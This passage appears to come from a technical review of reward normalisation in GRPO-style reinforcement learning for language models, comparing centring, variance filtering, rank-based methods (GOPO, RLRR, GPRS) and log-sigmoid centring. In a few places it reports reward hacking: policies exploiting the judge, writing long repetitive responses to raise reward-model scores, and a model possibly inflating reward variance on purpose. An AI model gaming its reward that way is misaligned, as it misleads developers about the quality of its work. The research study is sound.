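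Their version without the division also multiplies by a constant:

$$A_i=6\,\big(r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)\big).$$

Multiplying by 6 keeps typical advantages about as large as in standard GRPO. It is equivalent to dividing each score's difference from the group mean by about 0.167, so groups with a standard deviation below that get smaller advantages than under GRPO, and groups with a higher one get larger advantages. Prompt A has scores of 0, 0.5 and 1, and prompt B has scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The best response gets +3.0 for A and +0.3 for B, while GRPO gives +1.22 to both.

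The two versions learned at a similar pace at first. Later, the version without the division improved faster and reached a higher peak. One would expect this timing if close groups become more common as the policy improves, since the two formulas differ most on those groups.

Weng and colleagues describe this as a diagnostic experiment, not a main result. The policy was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and the judge was Qwen3-30B-A3B, while their main experiments use a newer judge and mostly other policies. They show smoothed curves and give no final scores. One curve is the training reward, which a policy can raise by exploiting the judge. The other is the reward on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. The IFEval reward is harder to exploit, but it does not measure the quality of open-ended writing such as stories.

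The main experiments all leave out the division, so they show that training without it works on open-ended tasks, but not that it works better than training with it. Four policies improved by 4.7 to 8.7 points on average over five benchmarks, and the smallest, Qwen3-4B, went from 59.4 to 79.8 on a creative writing test. Weng and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter policy on scores from a Skywork reward model, with the same optimisation settings. Its score on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 50.4 to 58.7, close to the 59.3 it reached with their own reward.

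A multiplier of 6 suits scores between 0 and 1. A reward model whose scores are several points apart would need a smaller multiplier, or the KL penalty would become much weaker relative to the rewards.

### Where removing the division failed

The clearest failure is in *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to call software tools. The policy had to put its reasoning, tool calls and answer inside the correct tags, and to name the right tools with the right parameters. The reward was the sum of two rule-based scores, 0 or 1 for the format and between −3 and 3 for the correctness of the calls. The averages below come from five runs of each method.

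| | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |

During training, the version without the division earned a higher correctness reward than standard GRPO. However, it averaged 0% on format, which means it failed to learn the format in every run.

The unequal reward scales are a likely reason. In a group of four where all the tool calls are equally wrong but one response has the right format, that response scores −2 and the others −3, so its centred advantage is +0.75. In another group of four where the formats are all alike but one response has perfectly correct calls, that response scores +3 and the others −3, so its centred advantage is +4.5. With the division, both responses get +1.73. Without it, the advantage for the right format is a sixth of the advantage for correct calls.

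The model also had few correctly formatted responses to learn from. If the untrained model produced the right format in 4.7% of its training responses, as it did on the benchmark, about 82% of groups of four contained no correctly formatted response. This explains slow learning better than it explains a fall to zero. The fall may have occurred because the correctness reward happened to favour responses that broke the format, but the paper does not examine this. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to instability and propose normalising each reward separately.

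This failure should not occur with a single learned score, because there is no second component on a smaller scale for it to outweigh. It could return if a developer adds a length penalty or a format check to a reward model's score, since the added term and the score will rarely share a scale. Weng and colleagues avoided the problem by converting all three parts of their reward to a range of 0 to 1 before combining them.

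However, the experiment suggests a risk in using centred-only training with learned scores. The policy learns most from the largest score gaps, so it may hardly learn a quality that matters to the developer but changes the reward model's score only slightly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a small gap means annotators would choose each response about equally often. This can happen when most annotators overlook something the developer cares about, such as a missing safety warning in an otherwise pleasant reply.

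*RAGEN-2*, the study of agents by Wang and colleagues, contains another result unfavourable to dropping the division. It compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, which drops both this division and the division by response length. On three of four tasks, the two scored within a point of each other. On the fourth, the frozen lake, GRPO succeeded 70.9% of the time and Dr. GRPO 23.2%.

That task gives a reward only for reaching the goal, so early successes are rare. With right-or-wrong rewards, a group in which one of 16 attempts succeeds has 48% of the weight of an evenly split group when GRPO divides by the standard deviation, and 23% when it does not. The division therefore helps a policy learn from rare successes. A factor of two seems too small to explain so large a difference, and the change in length normalisation may have contributed. Scores from a reward model are rarely all-or-nothing, so this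 case is quite different from dialogue or fiction.

Using one divisor for the whole batch might avoid both problems, but the evidence for it also comes from rule-based rewards. GDPO ends with this step, and Liu, Dong and colleagues report that training occasionally failed to converge without it. Neither Li and colleagues nor Weng and colleagues compared batch-wide scaling with centring alone, so their work does not show how well batch-wide scaling would perform with a learned score.

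### A larger constant in the denominator

Developers who want to keep some of the division can limit how strongly it acts on close groups. Most implementations already add a small constant $c$ to the standard deviation to prevent division by zero:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+c}.$$

$c$ is typically 0.0001 or less, which has no noticeable effect unless the scores are almost identical. A much larger $c$ shrinks the advantages, mainly in groups with close scores. An alternative is to divide by the standard deviation or $c$, whichever is larger. The table gives the root-mean-square size of the advantages, which is always 1 under plain group scaling.

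| Standard deviation of the scores | $c=0.0001$, added | $c=0.5$, added | $c=0.5$, as a minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

If $c$ is the minimum divisor, groups with a spread below $c$ get centred-only advantages (times a constant), and the rest get standard GRPO advantages. This handles outliers as well as near-ties. The four condolence letters get +0.6, +0.2, 0 and −0.8, and the letter that stopped mid-sentence still gets −1.73. Its penalty is about twice that of the worst condolence letter, whereas under centring alone it is fifteen times as large.

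For a well-calibrated Bradley–Terry model, the developer can choose $c$ from preference rates. If half the responses in a group score 1.0 higher than the other half, the standard deviation is 0.5, and 73% of people would prefer a response from the better half. Setting $c=0.5$ as a minimum gives full-sized updates to groups whose preferences are at least that clear and proportionally smaller updates to the rest. A judge that grades from 1 to 10 needs a different value, which the developer would have to find by experiment.

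A large constant discards no responses. It removes the difference between moderately and very spread-out groups, as the division already does, and it slows learning wherever close scores reflect real differences. Neither Li and colleagues nor Weng and colleagues tested a large constant, so the case for using one on open-ended tasks rests on this arithmetic.

### Skipping groups

A more drastic option is to leave groups with close scores out of the update. This is routine in mathematics. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, because their advantages are all zero, and samples more prompts to fill the batch. Learned scores are almost never exactly equal, so a developer has to set a threshold and skip any group whose scores have a standard deviation below it.

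If the division stays in place and the threshold is 0.15, a group with a standard deviation of 0.149 contributes nothing, while one with 0.151 gets full-sized advantages. Small groups can exceed the threshold by chance. Suppose a prompt's scores have a true standard deviation of 0.11, and noise accounts for 80% of the variance. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 7% of the prompt's groups of four will exceed 0.15. On average, only a fifth of each score gap in those groups is real, yet they count as much as any other group.

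The filter also discards any accurate information in the scores of the groups it skips. If the developer leaves those groups out of the loss entirely, it removes their KL penalty too. Late in training, when most groups have close scores, the filter could stop the policy from learning fine distinctions at all. It would most often remove prompts whose responses readers disagree about, such as requests for poems.

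Some developers may prefer to skip groups that already score well, because they expect little improvement from penalising the worst of four excellent letters. This requires a given score to indicate the same quality on every prompt. Scores from a judge with a fixed standard for "9 out of 10" may meet this requirement, but a Bradley–Terry model's scores do not, because their level can differ arbitrarily between prompts. If limericks score around 3 and legal advice around 1, a cut-off of 2.5 would skip most limericks, including bad ones, and keep nearly all the legal advice, including the best. The developer would need a separate cut-off for each prompt.

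### Ranking prompts by variance

*RAGEN-2* filters prompts by the variance of their rewards, without a fixed threshold. For each batch, Wang and colleagues compute the variance of each prompt's rewards and sort the prompts from highest to lowest. They then keep prompts from the top of the list until these account for a chosen share of the total variance, usually 90%.

Suppose eight prompts have variances of 1.00, 0.80, 0.50, 0.20, 0.05, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. The total is 2.60, and 90% of that is 2.34. The first three prompts add up to 2.30 and the fourth brings the sum to 2.50, so the filter keeps the first four. If all eight variances were equal, it would keep every prompt. The number of prompts kept therefore depends on how the variance is spread across the batch. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't change which prompts are kept.

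On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a 3-billion-parameter model succeeded 12.9% of the time without the filter and 23.6% with it, although the filter kept an average of only 3.2 of every 8 prompts. Wang and colleagues also tried keeping all the prompts but only the highest- and lowest-scoring attempts at each, and the success rate was 16.8%. They reason that picking the extremes from a prompt with little real variation mostly selects noise. They also trained four models, each on a different quarter of the prompts ranked by variance. The models trained on the two high-variance quarters succeeded 21.1% and 19.5% of the time, and those trained on the two low-variance quarters 10.7% and 11.0%.

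The benefit varied by task and algorithm, as these changes in success rate (in percentage points) show:

| | Sokoban | Frozen lake | MetaMathQA | Countdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | +9.0 | −3.0 | +1.2 | +2.2 |
| Dr. GRPO | −0.4 | +0.6 | +1.4 | +1.4 |
| PPO | +16.0 | +10.9 | +0.6 | 0.0 |

MetaMathQA and Countdown are mathematics tasks. In the table, filtering adds little to Dr. GRPO, as one might expect, because its centred-only advantages are already small on low-variance prompts. But PPO, which also does not divide by a group's standard deviation, gained more from filtering than GRPO on both games. Filtering also removes the KL and entropy terms from low-variance prompts, the benefit Wang and colleagues emphasise, and this may partly explain PPO's larger gain.

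As a quick check before using the filter, they suggest dividing the standard deviation of the prompts' variances by their mean. A high ratio means some prompts' scores vary much more than others', so the filter can distinguish between them. In two Sokoban settings the ratio was 1.29 and 1.16, and filtering improved performance by 4.6 and 3.2 points. In a frozen-lake setting the ratio was 0.33, and filtering reduced performance by 5 points. The ratio is about 1.1 for the eight prompts in the example. Three settings are too few to establish a rule, but the check needs only one batch of scores.

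Filtering groups by reward variance works poorly when the variance comes from noise. Wang and colleagues showed this by making the lake more slippery, so that the agent more often moved in a direction it had not chosen. The filter kept a clear advantage up to a 50% chance of slipping, but the advantage disappeared at 80% and above.

Reward models could run into the same limit. If the last of the eight prompts were replaced with one that had a variance of 0.25 in true quality and 4 in noise, its total of 4.25 would put it at the top of the list, although 94% of that is noise. It would also raise the 90% mark enough to exclude the prompt with a variance of 0.20. A group in which one response exploits a flaw in the reward model would rank high for the same reason. Wang and colleagues mention a related risk, that a capable model might inflate the variance on purpose.

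*RAGEN-2* shows that variance filters can work, but its games, mathematics, web shopping and programming tasks all have rewards from rules or an environment. It therefore doesn't show that the filters work with learned scores on open-ended tasks.

### Grading again where it matters

Filters and constants reduce the influence of unreliable scores. Averaging several grades from a sampled judge makes the scores themselves more reliable, and the number of grades needed depends on the prompt. Let $s^2$ be the variance of true quality, $t^2$ the noise variance of a single grade and $q$ the largest acceptable share of noise. The required number of independent grades is

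$$K=\frac{t^2}{s^2}\cdot\frac{1-q}{q}.$$

For the close prompt, with $s=0.05$ and $t=0.1$, it takes 4 grades per response to reduce the noise to half the variance and 16 to reduce it to a fifth. For the mixed prompt, with $s=1$, one grade per response is enough to reduce it to 1%. To use fewer grades, a procedure could grade every response once and then regrade only the groups whose scores are close.

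Weng and colleagues timed a training step at 563 seconds, 247 of which were spent on grading after the policy had finished generating responses. Grading each response four times would lengthen the step to about 1,300 seconds on the same hardware. Running the judge during generation cut the original step to 449 seconds, and a faster judge cut it to 337, so part of the grading time can be avoided.

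Weng and colleagues regraded responses only to measure reliability and did not train on the averages, but their ablation hints at what better grades can do. Training the 7-billion-parameter policy on one overall grade per response raised its WritingBench score by 2.8 points, while training it on the weighted average of verdicts on separate criteria raised the score by 7.5. Averaging verdicts lets independent errors cancel, but the judge also has specific criteria to check, and the experiment cannot separate these effects.

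Regrading does not help with a scalar reward model, whose errors are the same each time, or with a judge's consistent biases.

### Weighting by uncertainty

The last remedy keeps every group but gives less weight to those with unreliable scores. If quality and noise both follow normal distributions, the best estimate of a response's true centred quality is its centred score multiplied by the share of the variance that is not noise. With $v$ as the total variance of the group's scores, the weight is

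$$w=\max\!\left(0,\;1-\frac{t^2}{v}\right).$$

This gives a weight of 0.99 for the mixed prompt and 0.20 for the close one. If a group's scores vary less than noise alone would make them, the weight is zero, so the formula filters out the group as a threshold would. Above that point, the weight rises gradually instead of jumping.

The algorithm has to apply the weight $w$ after dividing the scores by their standard deviation, or instead of dividing. If it multiplies the scores by $w$ first, the division cancels the weight. In a batch of just these two prompts, applying the weights after the division lowers noise from 40% of the total variance to about 4%, compared with 2% for centring alone.

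The formula needs an estimate of $t$. Repeated grading supplies one for a sampled judge. For scalar reward models, developers can train several on different samples of the preference data and see how far they disagree. The comparison has to use gaps between scores, because each model's level is arbitrary. Suppose three reward models score two letters as follows:

| | First letter | Second letter | Gap |
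|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3.0 | 2.8 | +0.2 |
| Model 2 | 5.1 | 5.2 | −0.1 |
| Model 3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | +0.3 |

The scores for the first letter range from 1.0 to 5.1, mostly because each model's score level is arbitrary rather than because the models disagree about the letter. The gaps between the two letters' scores average +0.13 with a standard deviation of 0.17, so the models do not reliably score one letter above the other, and this pair should get a low weight.

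Agreement among reward models is weaker evidence that a score gap is reliable than disagreement is that it is unreliable, because the models can share a bias. If annotators tended to choose letters with bulleted lists, all three models will have learned to score lists higher, and they will produce similar gaps that have nothing to do with quality. The weight would then be close to 1 in exactly the groups where the bias decides the ranking. Training and running several reward models also multiplies the compute needed for scoring. Neither of the two open-ended comparisons, by Li and colleagues and by Weng and colleagues, includes uncertainty weights, so it is unknown whether these weights would improve on leaving the division out.

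## Using ranks or pairwise comparisons instead of scores

Rank-based methods use only the order of the scores in a group. The best letter gets a fixed positive advantage and the worst a fixed negative one, whether their scores differ by 3.0 or by 0.03.

*GOPO* (Choi, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gives the main argument for using ranks or pairwise comparisons instead of scores. Reward models learn from comparisons, so they should be better at telling which of two responses people prefer than at measuring the quality of either one. On this view, training should use the order of the responses and ignore the size of their scores.

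### Is the order more reliable than the gaps?

The Bradley–Terry loss does not determine the absolute level of a score, but group centring already removes that level. Ranks also discard the gaps between scores, which the loss does train. If 60% of annotators prefer one kind of letter to another, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 0.4, so a network that predicts a gap of 3.0 has a higher loss even though it has the order right.

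Niu, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Absolute to Relative* that this training nevertheless makes gaps unreliable. For a single pair with gap $\delta$, the derivative of the loss is $\sigma(\delta)-1$, which is negative for every finite gap, so training always widens the gap. However, if a share $p$ of annotators prefer the first response, the average derivative is $\sigma(\delta)-p$, which reaches zero at a finite gap. The gap therefore grows without limit only if the labels never conflict or the network memorises them. The network can memorise them in practice because a typical dataset includes each response in only one comparison.

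If the reward model doubles every gap between scores, dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the error, so ranks offer no advantage in correcting it. Ranks can help when the distortion is uneven, for example when the model inflates large gaps but not small ones.

Choi and colleagues say their method amplifies "small but reliable ordinal differences". But the order is least reliable when scores are close, as with the two letters that a noisy reward model put in the wrong order 36% of the time.

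### GOPO

Group Ordinal Policy Optimization (GOPO) changes only the advantage formula in GRPO. It sorts the $G$ responses by score, gives the best one rank 1 and the worst rank $G$, and sets

$$A_i=2-(\text{rank}_i-1)\,\frac{4}{G-1}.$$

In a group of eight responses without ties, the advantages are always +2, +1.43, +0.86, +0.29, −0.29, −0.86, −1.43 and −2.

Choi and colleagues compared GOPO with standard GRPO on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each training step used 128 prompts with eight responses each. The policies learned to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) or to answer chat requests (UltraChat). A Skywork reward model scored the responses, except those from the smallest policy on UltraChat, which a model called QRM scored. GPT-5 then compared the two policies' responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and the response that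 did better on most of these criteria won.

The table shows GOPO's win rates, averaged over eight or ten checkpoints and three sampling temperatures (which control how random the responses are). A win rate of 0.5 means the two methods did equally well.

| Policy | TL;DR, average | TL;DR, range | UltraChat, average | UltraChat, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.55 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.51 | 0.47–0.57 |
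| 4B | 0.53 | 0.46–0.60 | 0.53 | 0.47–0.60 |
| 8B | 0.57 | 0.52–0.61 | 0.53 | 0.46–0.59 |

GOPO was clearly better at summarising with the 8-billion-parameter policy, where it won at every checkpoint and temperature. On UltraChat the two methods were close. Choi and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that GOPO's final policy is guaranteed to tie or win whenever training stops. With the 4-billion-parameter policy on TL;DR, GOPO's win rate averaged 0.57 over the first three checkpoints and 0.50 over the last three.

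They also report that GOPO matched GRPO's best validation reward (the average reward-model score on held-out prompts) in about half the training steps. At that point, GPT-5 rated GOPO's responses about equal to the final GRPO policy's, with a win rate between 0.50 and 0.53 in the five settings where they report one. GOPO therefore seems to have raised the score faster without producing much better responses at a given score.

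### Larger steps or better ones?

GOPO's advantages are larger than GRPO's, which could by itself make learning faster. Their mean square is

$$\frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)},$$

or 1.71 in groups of eight, while group scaling always gives 1. Choi and colleagues prove that the squared size of the gradient's random part grows by the same ratio, assuming that the responses' gradients are uncorrelated and equally variable. They link this to a faster rise in the KL divergence from the reference model.

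The square root of 1.71 is 1.31, so a typical GOPO advantage is about 31% larger than a typical GRPO advantage. In many groups, the methods may otherwise differ little. For large groups of normally distributed scores, the correlation between scores and ranks is $\sqrt{3/\pi}$, or about 0.98, so GOPO's advantages are close to GRPO's multiplied by a constant. With two responses per prompt, they are exactly twice GRPO's.

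With plain gradient steps, a constant factor of 1.31 would let a policy cover the same distance in 76% of the steps, which is not enough to explain a halving of the steps. Adam would cancel most of its effect on step size, but the KL penalty would still be weaker relative to the reward, as if the developer had lowered $\beta$ by about a quarter.

No run in the paper controls for this. Choi and colleagues use a KL budget to equalise KL divergence across model sizes, but not between GOPO and GRPO. They stop training the larger policies once GOPO's KL divergence reaches the level of the smallest policy after 500 steps, then compare the two methods at equal numbers of steps. Dividing GOPO's advantages by 1.31, or comparing the two policies at equal KL divergence, would have separated the effect of ranks from that of scale.

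### Near-ties in every group

Ranks limit the influence of outliers. When one letter in a group of four stops mid-sentence and scores −6, GRPO gives the three good letters nearly equal advantages, while GOPO spaces their advantages 1.33 apart. No GOPO advantage exceeds 2, whereas the limit on GRPO's advantages rises with group size.

GOPO's even spacing of ranks also enlarges near-ties. In a group of eight, responses with neighbouring ranks always have advantages 0.57 apart. If the group's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and two neighbours' scores differ by 0.01, GRPO puts their advantages 0.01 apart, so GOPO's difference is 57 times as large. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, magnifies small gaps mainly when all the scores in a group are close, whereas using ranks also magnifies them in widely spread groups.

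Ranks also give every untied group the same total weight, as group scaling does, however noisy its scores are.

### Rankings from scores and from a ranking model

Niu and colleagues use ranks in a method called Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR). For open-ended tasks, it replaces each score with a reward between 0 and 1,

$$\frac{r_{\max}-\text{rank}_i}{r_{\max}-1},$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the lowest place in the ranking, and feeds these rewards into GRPO's usual formula. With eight different ranks and group scaling, the advantages run evenly from +1.53 to −1.53.

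The method's even spacing of rewards protects it against outliers. Niu and colleagues attribute its stability to the fact that rewards between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, but group scaling then brings the variance back to 1, so that limit no longer holds in the update.

A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy was trained on writing tasks with two existing reward models, and the results were scored with WritingBench's own judge model.

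| Training signal | GRPO on scores | GRPO on ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork reward model (8B) | 72.88 | 73.64 |
| URM reward model (8B) | 73.12 | 74.71 |
| Ranking Reward Model | – | 81.33 |

The policy scored 70.90 before reinforcement learning. Converting reward scores to ranks added 0.76 points with one reward model and 1.59 with the other, and improved results in all six subject areas with both. These gains are small and have no error intervals, but they are better evidence for ranks than GOPO's win rates, because group scaling makes the advantages equally large with scores and with ranks.

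The much higher score in the last row comes from a different kind of reward model. The Ranking Reward Model takes four responses together and outputs one of their 24 possible orderings. Niu and colleagues argue that it can evaluate responses better because it compares them side by side. They built its training rankings mainly from a scalar model's scores and used a stronger language model where those scores contradicted known correct answers. Because the Ranking Reward Model also differs from the other two models in its training data, the experiment cannot show how much of the gain comes from ranking.

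A test on mathematics gives another reason for caution. Niu and colleagues kept correct answers above incorrect ones but ordered the answers within each category at random. Average accuracy was 37.5%, compared with 36.3% for GRPO and 38.0% for the Ranking Reward Model. Most of the improvement over GRPO therefore didn't depend on the model's judgements of quality. They attribute it to the strict priority given to correct answers, a priority that open-ended tasks don't have.

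The ranking model also orders only four responses at a time, while their groups have eight, so the method splits each group into two sets of four and combines the two orders. In mathematics, correctness and length help to combine them. For stories, the two orders alone do not determine whether the best response in one set beats the second-best in the other. If the split is random, the second-best of all eight has a 43% chance of being in the same set as the best, where it ranks second. Otherwise, it ranks first in its own set.

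### Win rates within the group

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models via Group Preference Reward Shaping*, reach almost the same advantages from a different starting point. They want each new policy to write responses that beat those of the previous one. Storing the previous policy's responses would be costly, so their method, GPRS, compares each response with its own group instead. The reward is the share of the group that it matches or beats,

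$$B_i=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}\mathbf{1}\big[r_i\ge r_j\big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not, and the sum includes the response itself. GPRS then subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation.

In a group of eight without ties, the advantages run from +0.44 to −0.44 in steps of 0.125. GOPO's advantages are 4.57 times as large at every rank, so both methods push the policy in exactly the same direction.

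As groups grow, $B_i$ approaches the response's percentile among the policy's possible responses to that prompt. The letter that usually wins by 0.1 but sometimes loses by 3.0 therefore becomes more likely even in very large groups, where group scaling would make it less likely.

Zhu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited samples and no KL penalty, each update produces a policy that beats its predecessor at least half the time. The reward model determines which response wins, so the proof does not account for the reward model's errors. Even if each policy beats the one before it, a later policy can still lose to an earlier one more than half the time. Suppose the first policy's responses always score 3, the second's score 4 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and the third's score 5 with probability 0.45 and 2 otherwise. The second beats the first 60% of the time and the third beats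 the second 67% of the time, but the third loses to the first 55% of the time.

A second version of the method guards against this by weighting each comparison by how likely the reference model is to write the other response, relative to the current policy. The weighted comparisons estimate the win rate against the reference model. Zhu and colleagues prove that, under the same idealised conditions, this win rate never falls. In practice, the two versions performed about equally on dialogue, with average win rates of 65.4% and 65.0%.

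The main experiments trained two policies on TL;DR and on Anthropic-HH, a dialogue dataset. GPT-4o-mini compared each trained policy with its starting point. REINFORCE++ normalises rewards across the batch instead of the group.

| Dataset and policy | GRPO | REINFORCE++ | GPRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, Llama 3 8B | 52.5% | 51.1% | 59.6% |
| TL;DR, Pythia 2.8B | 57.6% | 65.6% | 66.5% |
| Anthropic-HH, Llama 3 8B | 55.1% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
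| Anthropic-HH, Pythia 2.8B | 56.0% | 55.5% | 64.3% |

GPRS beat GRPO by 7 to 11 points in every setting. REINFORCE++ came within a point of GPRS in two settings and trailed it by more than eight in the others, so batch-wide normalisation can work well with a learned score, though not consistently. When Zhu and colleagues varied the reward model's size from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, GPRS's results changed less than those of the other two methods.

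Models trained with GRPO and REINFORCE++ came to score much higher on the reward model, but partly by writing very long responses that often contained repetitive or uninformative content. GPRS did not show this pattern. Ranks may have helped, but so may GPRS's smaller advantages. A typical GPRS advantage is about 0.29, compared with 1 for GRPO, so at the same $\beta$ its KL penalty is about 3.5 times as strong relative to the reward. That would restrain this kind of reward hacking with or without ranks.

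GOPO's advantages are larger than GRPO's, GPRS's are smaller, and RLRR's are the same size. All three methods did better than GRPO on open-ended tasks, so the scale of the advantages is unlikely to explain every result. But each study used standard GRPO as its baseline, which divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. None of them compared ranks on an open-ended task with advantages that were centred but not divided, so some of the benefit might come from leaving out the division.

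### Asking a judge about pairs

GPRS derives its comparisons from scores, so they are always consistent. If the first letter beats the second and the second beats the third, the first beats the third. A judge that compares two responses at a time can give contradictory verdicts, which is useful for near-ties. Suppose eight letters are equally good and the judge's verdict on each pair is an independent coin toss. The contradictory verdicts partly cancel, and the letters' win rates typically differ from one half by about 0.19. Sorting eight noisy scores always produces a full ranking, so the win rates typically differ from one half by 0.33. However, a judge with a consistent bias towards bulleted lists would produce a stable ranking even of equally good letters.

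Gao and colleagues analyse within-group win rates in their work on rewards that depend on the rest of the group. Every win for one response is a loss for another, so the group's average win rate is always one half, and an algorithm that tried to raise that average would have no learning signal. GRPO still learns because it credits each response for beating the others. Gao and colleagues therefore class this reward as harmless on its own, citing Pref-GRPO, a method for training image generators.

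The group's mean does change the balance when a developer adds a win rate to an ordinary reward, such as a format check. The win-rate term gets $G/(G-1)$ times its intended weight, which is 14% more in groups of eight and twice as much in groups of two.

### The number of comparisons and the treatment of ties

A scalar reward model scores each response once, and sorting the scores takes almost no compute, whereas a pairwise judge has to compare every pair of responses.

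| Method, groups of eight | Readings per group | Pairs with a direct comparison | Equal responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOPO | 8 single responses | 28, by sorting | No rule |
| GPRS | 8 single responses | 28, by sorting | A win for both |
| Ranking Reward Model | 2 sets of four | 12 | Always puts one first |
| Pairwise judge | 28 pairs | 28 | Depends on the judge |

With 16 responses, a pairwise judge would need 120 comparisons to cover every pair, or 240 if it judged each pair in both orders to offset a preference for the first response. The Ranking Reward Model takes little compute by comparison. Niu and colleagues estimate that training with it takes 79.1 GPU-hours per 100 steps, compared with 85.5 for a scalar reward model.

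Ties matter mainly with judges that give whole-number grades. GOPO's formula requires a different rank for every response. If eight letters all receive a 7, the sorting routine has to break the ties, perhaps by the order in which the policy wrote the letters. The letters then get advantages from +2 to −2 although the judge graded them equally, whereas GRPO and GPRS would give each letter zero. Statisticians usually give tied items their average rank, which would also produce zeros here.

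Counting a tie as a win for both responses has a less obvious effect. Suppose seven of the eight letters tie and one differs.

| Grades | Advantage of the odd one out, GPRS | With half a win for each tie |
|---|---|---|
| One 8, seven 7s | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| One 7, seven 8s | −0.77 | −0.44 |

GPRS counts tied letters as beating one another, so when seven letters tie, a single better letter gets only a small reward, while a single worse letter gets a penalty seven times as large. Counting a tie as half a win removes this asymmetry. Zhu and colleagues used continuous scores for their open-ended tasks, so GPRS's tie rule probably had little effect there, but it would matter with a judge's coarse grades.

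### Four near-equal letters

If four condolence letters score 2.84, 2.81, 2.80 and 2.80, the Bradley–Terry model implies that 51% of people would prefer the first to the last.

| Method | 2.84 | 2.81 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred only | +0.028 | −0.003 | −0.013 | −0.013 |
| GRPO | +1.68 | −0.15 | −0.76 | −0.76 |
| GOPO, tie broken arbitrarily | +2.00 | +0.67 | −0.67 | −2.00 |
| RLRR, tie broken arbitrarily | +1.34 | +0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
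| GPRS | +0.31 | +0.06 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| Bradley–Terry win rate | +0.009 | −0.001 | −0.004 | −0.004 |

GOPO treats the two tied letters most differently, penalising one three times as much as the other. GPRS's numbers are smaller, but they would be no larger if the first three scores were 6, 4 and 2 and the last two letters still tied. GPRS therefore gives this group as much influence as a group with clear differences, relative to the rest of the batch.

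The last row replaces each all-or-nothing win with the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to it. A letter's reward is the average of $\sigma(r_i-r_j)$ over the other letters, and the method then subtracts the group's mean. Here the advantages are almost proportional to the centred scores, so near-ties produce only small differences in advantage. Outliers also have limited influence, because no win can count for more than 1. In the group with scores of 2.2, 2.1, 2.0 and −6, the advantages are +0.19, +0.17, +0.14 and −0.50, while centring alone gives the last letter −6.08. This version needs no extra readings, but it relies on the size of the gaps, which rank methods are designed to avoid. Choi, Niu, Zhu and their colleagues did not test it.

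## Log-sigmoid centring and other bounded rewards

The Bradley–Terry win rate compares each letter with the other letters in its group. A developer can instead compare every letter with a fixed reference, such as one the policy wrote before training. The sigmoid then gives the predicted share of readers who would prefer the new letter to the reference. A reward based on that share stops growing once almost all readers would prefer the new letter.

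### Deriving LSC from a definition of "good"

Any increasing transformation of the scores keeps the responses in the same order but changes the policy that training produces. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), Wang and colleagues ask which transformation to use. They treat each response as either good ($G=1$) or not, and their goal is for the trained model to match the starting model's distribution restricted to good responses.

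One could do this without any training, by sampling letters and throwing away each one that a reader does not judge good. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the letters that remain:

$$p(y\mid x,G=1)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;p(G=1\mid x,y)}{p(G=1\mid x)}.$$

The denominator is the same for every response to a prompt, so it only makes the probabilities sum to one. An exponent adjusts how strict the selection is:

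$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;p(G=1\mid x,y)^{1/\beta}.$$

When $1/\beta$ is a whole number, this is the same as keeping a letter only if $1/\beta$ independent readers all judge it good. At $\beta=0.05$, twenty readers would all have to judge it good.

The next step uses the known solution of the KL-regularised objective. If training maximises some utility $u(x,y)$ in place of the score, the optimal policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{u(x,y)/\beta}$. This matches the target if

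$$u(x,y)=\log p(G=1\mid x,y).$$

It remains to define "good". Wang and colleagues call a response good if a reader would prefer it to a chosen reference response. The Bradley–Terry model gives the probability of that preference, so the utility is

$$u(x,y)=\log\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r^{\text{ref}}(x)\big),$$

where $r^{\text{ref}}(x)$, the reference reward, is the reference response's score. This is log-sigmoid centring (LSC). The constant that preference data leave undetermined is part of both scores, so it cancels.

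### The shape of the curve

Let $z$ be a response's score minus the reference reward. The slope of $\log\sigma(z)$ is $\sigma(-z)$, the predicted share of readers who would prefer the reference. The slope is 0.95 three points below the reference, so LSC keeps almost all of a small difference in score there. The slope falls to 0.5 at the reference and 0.05 three points above it.

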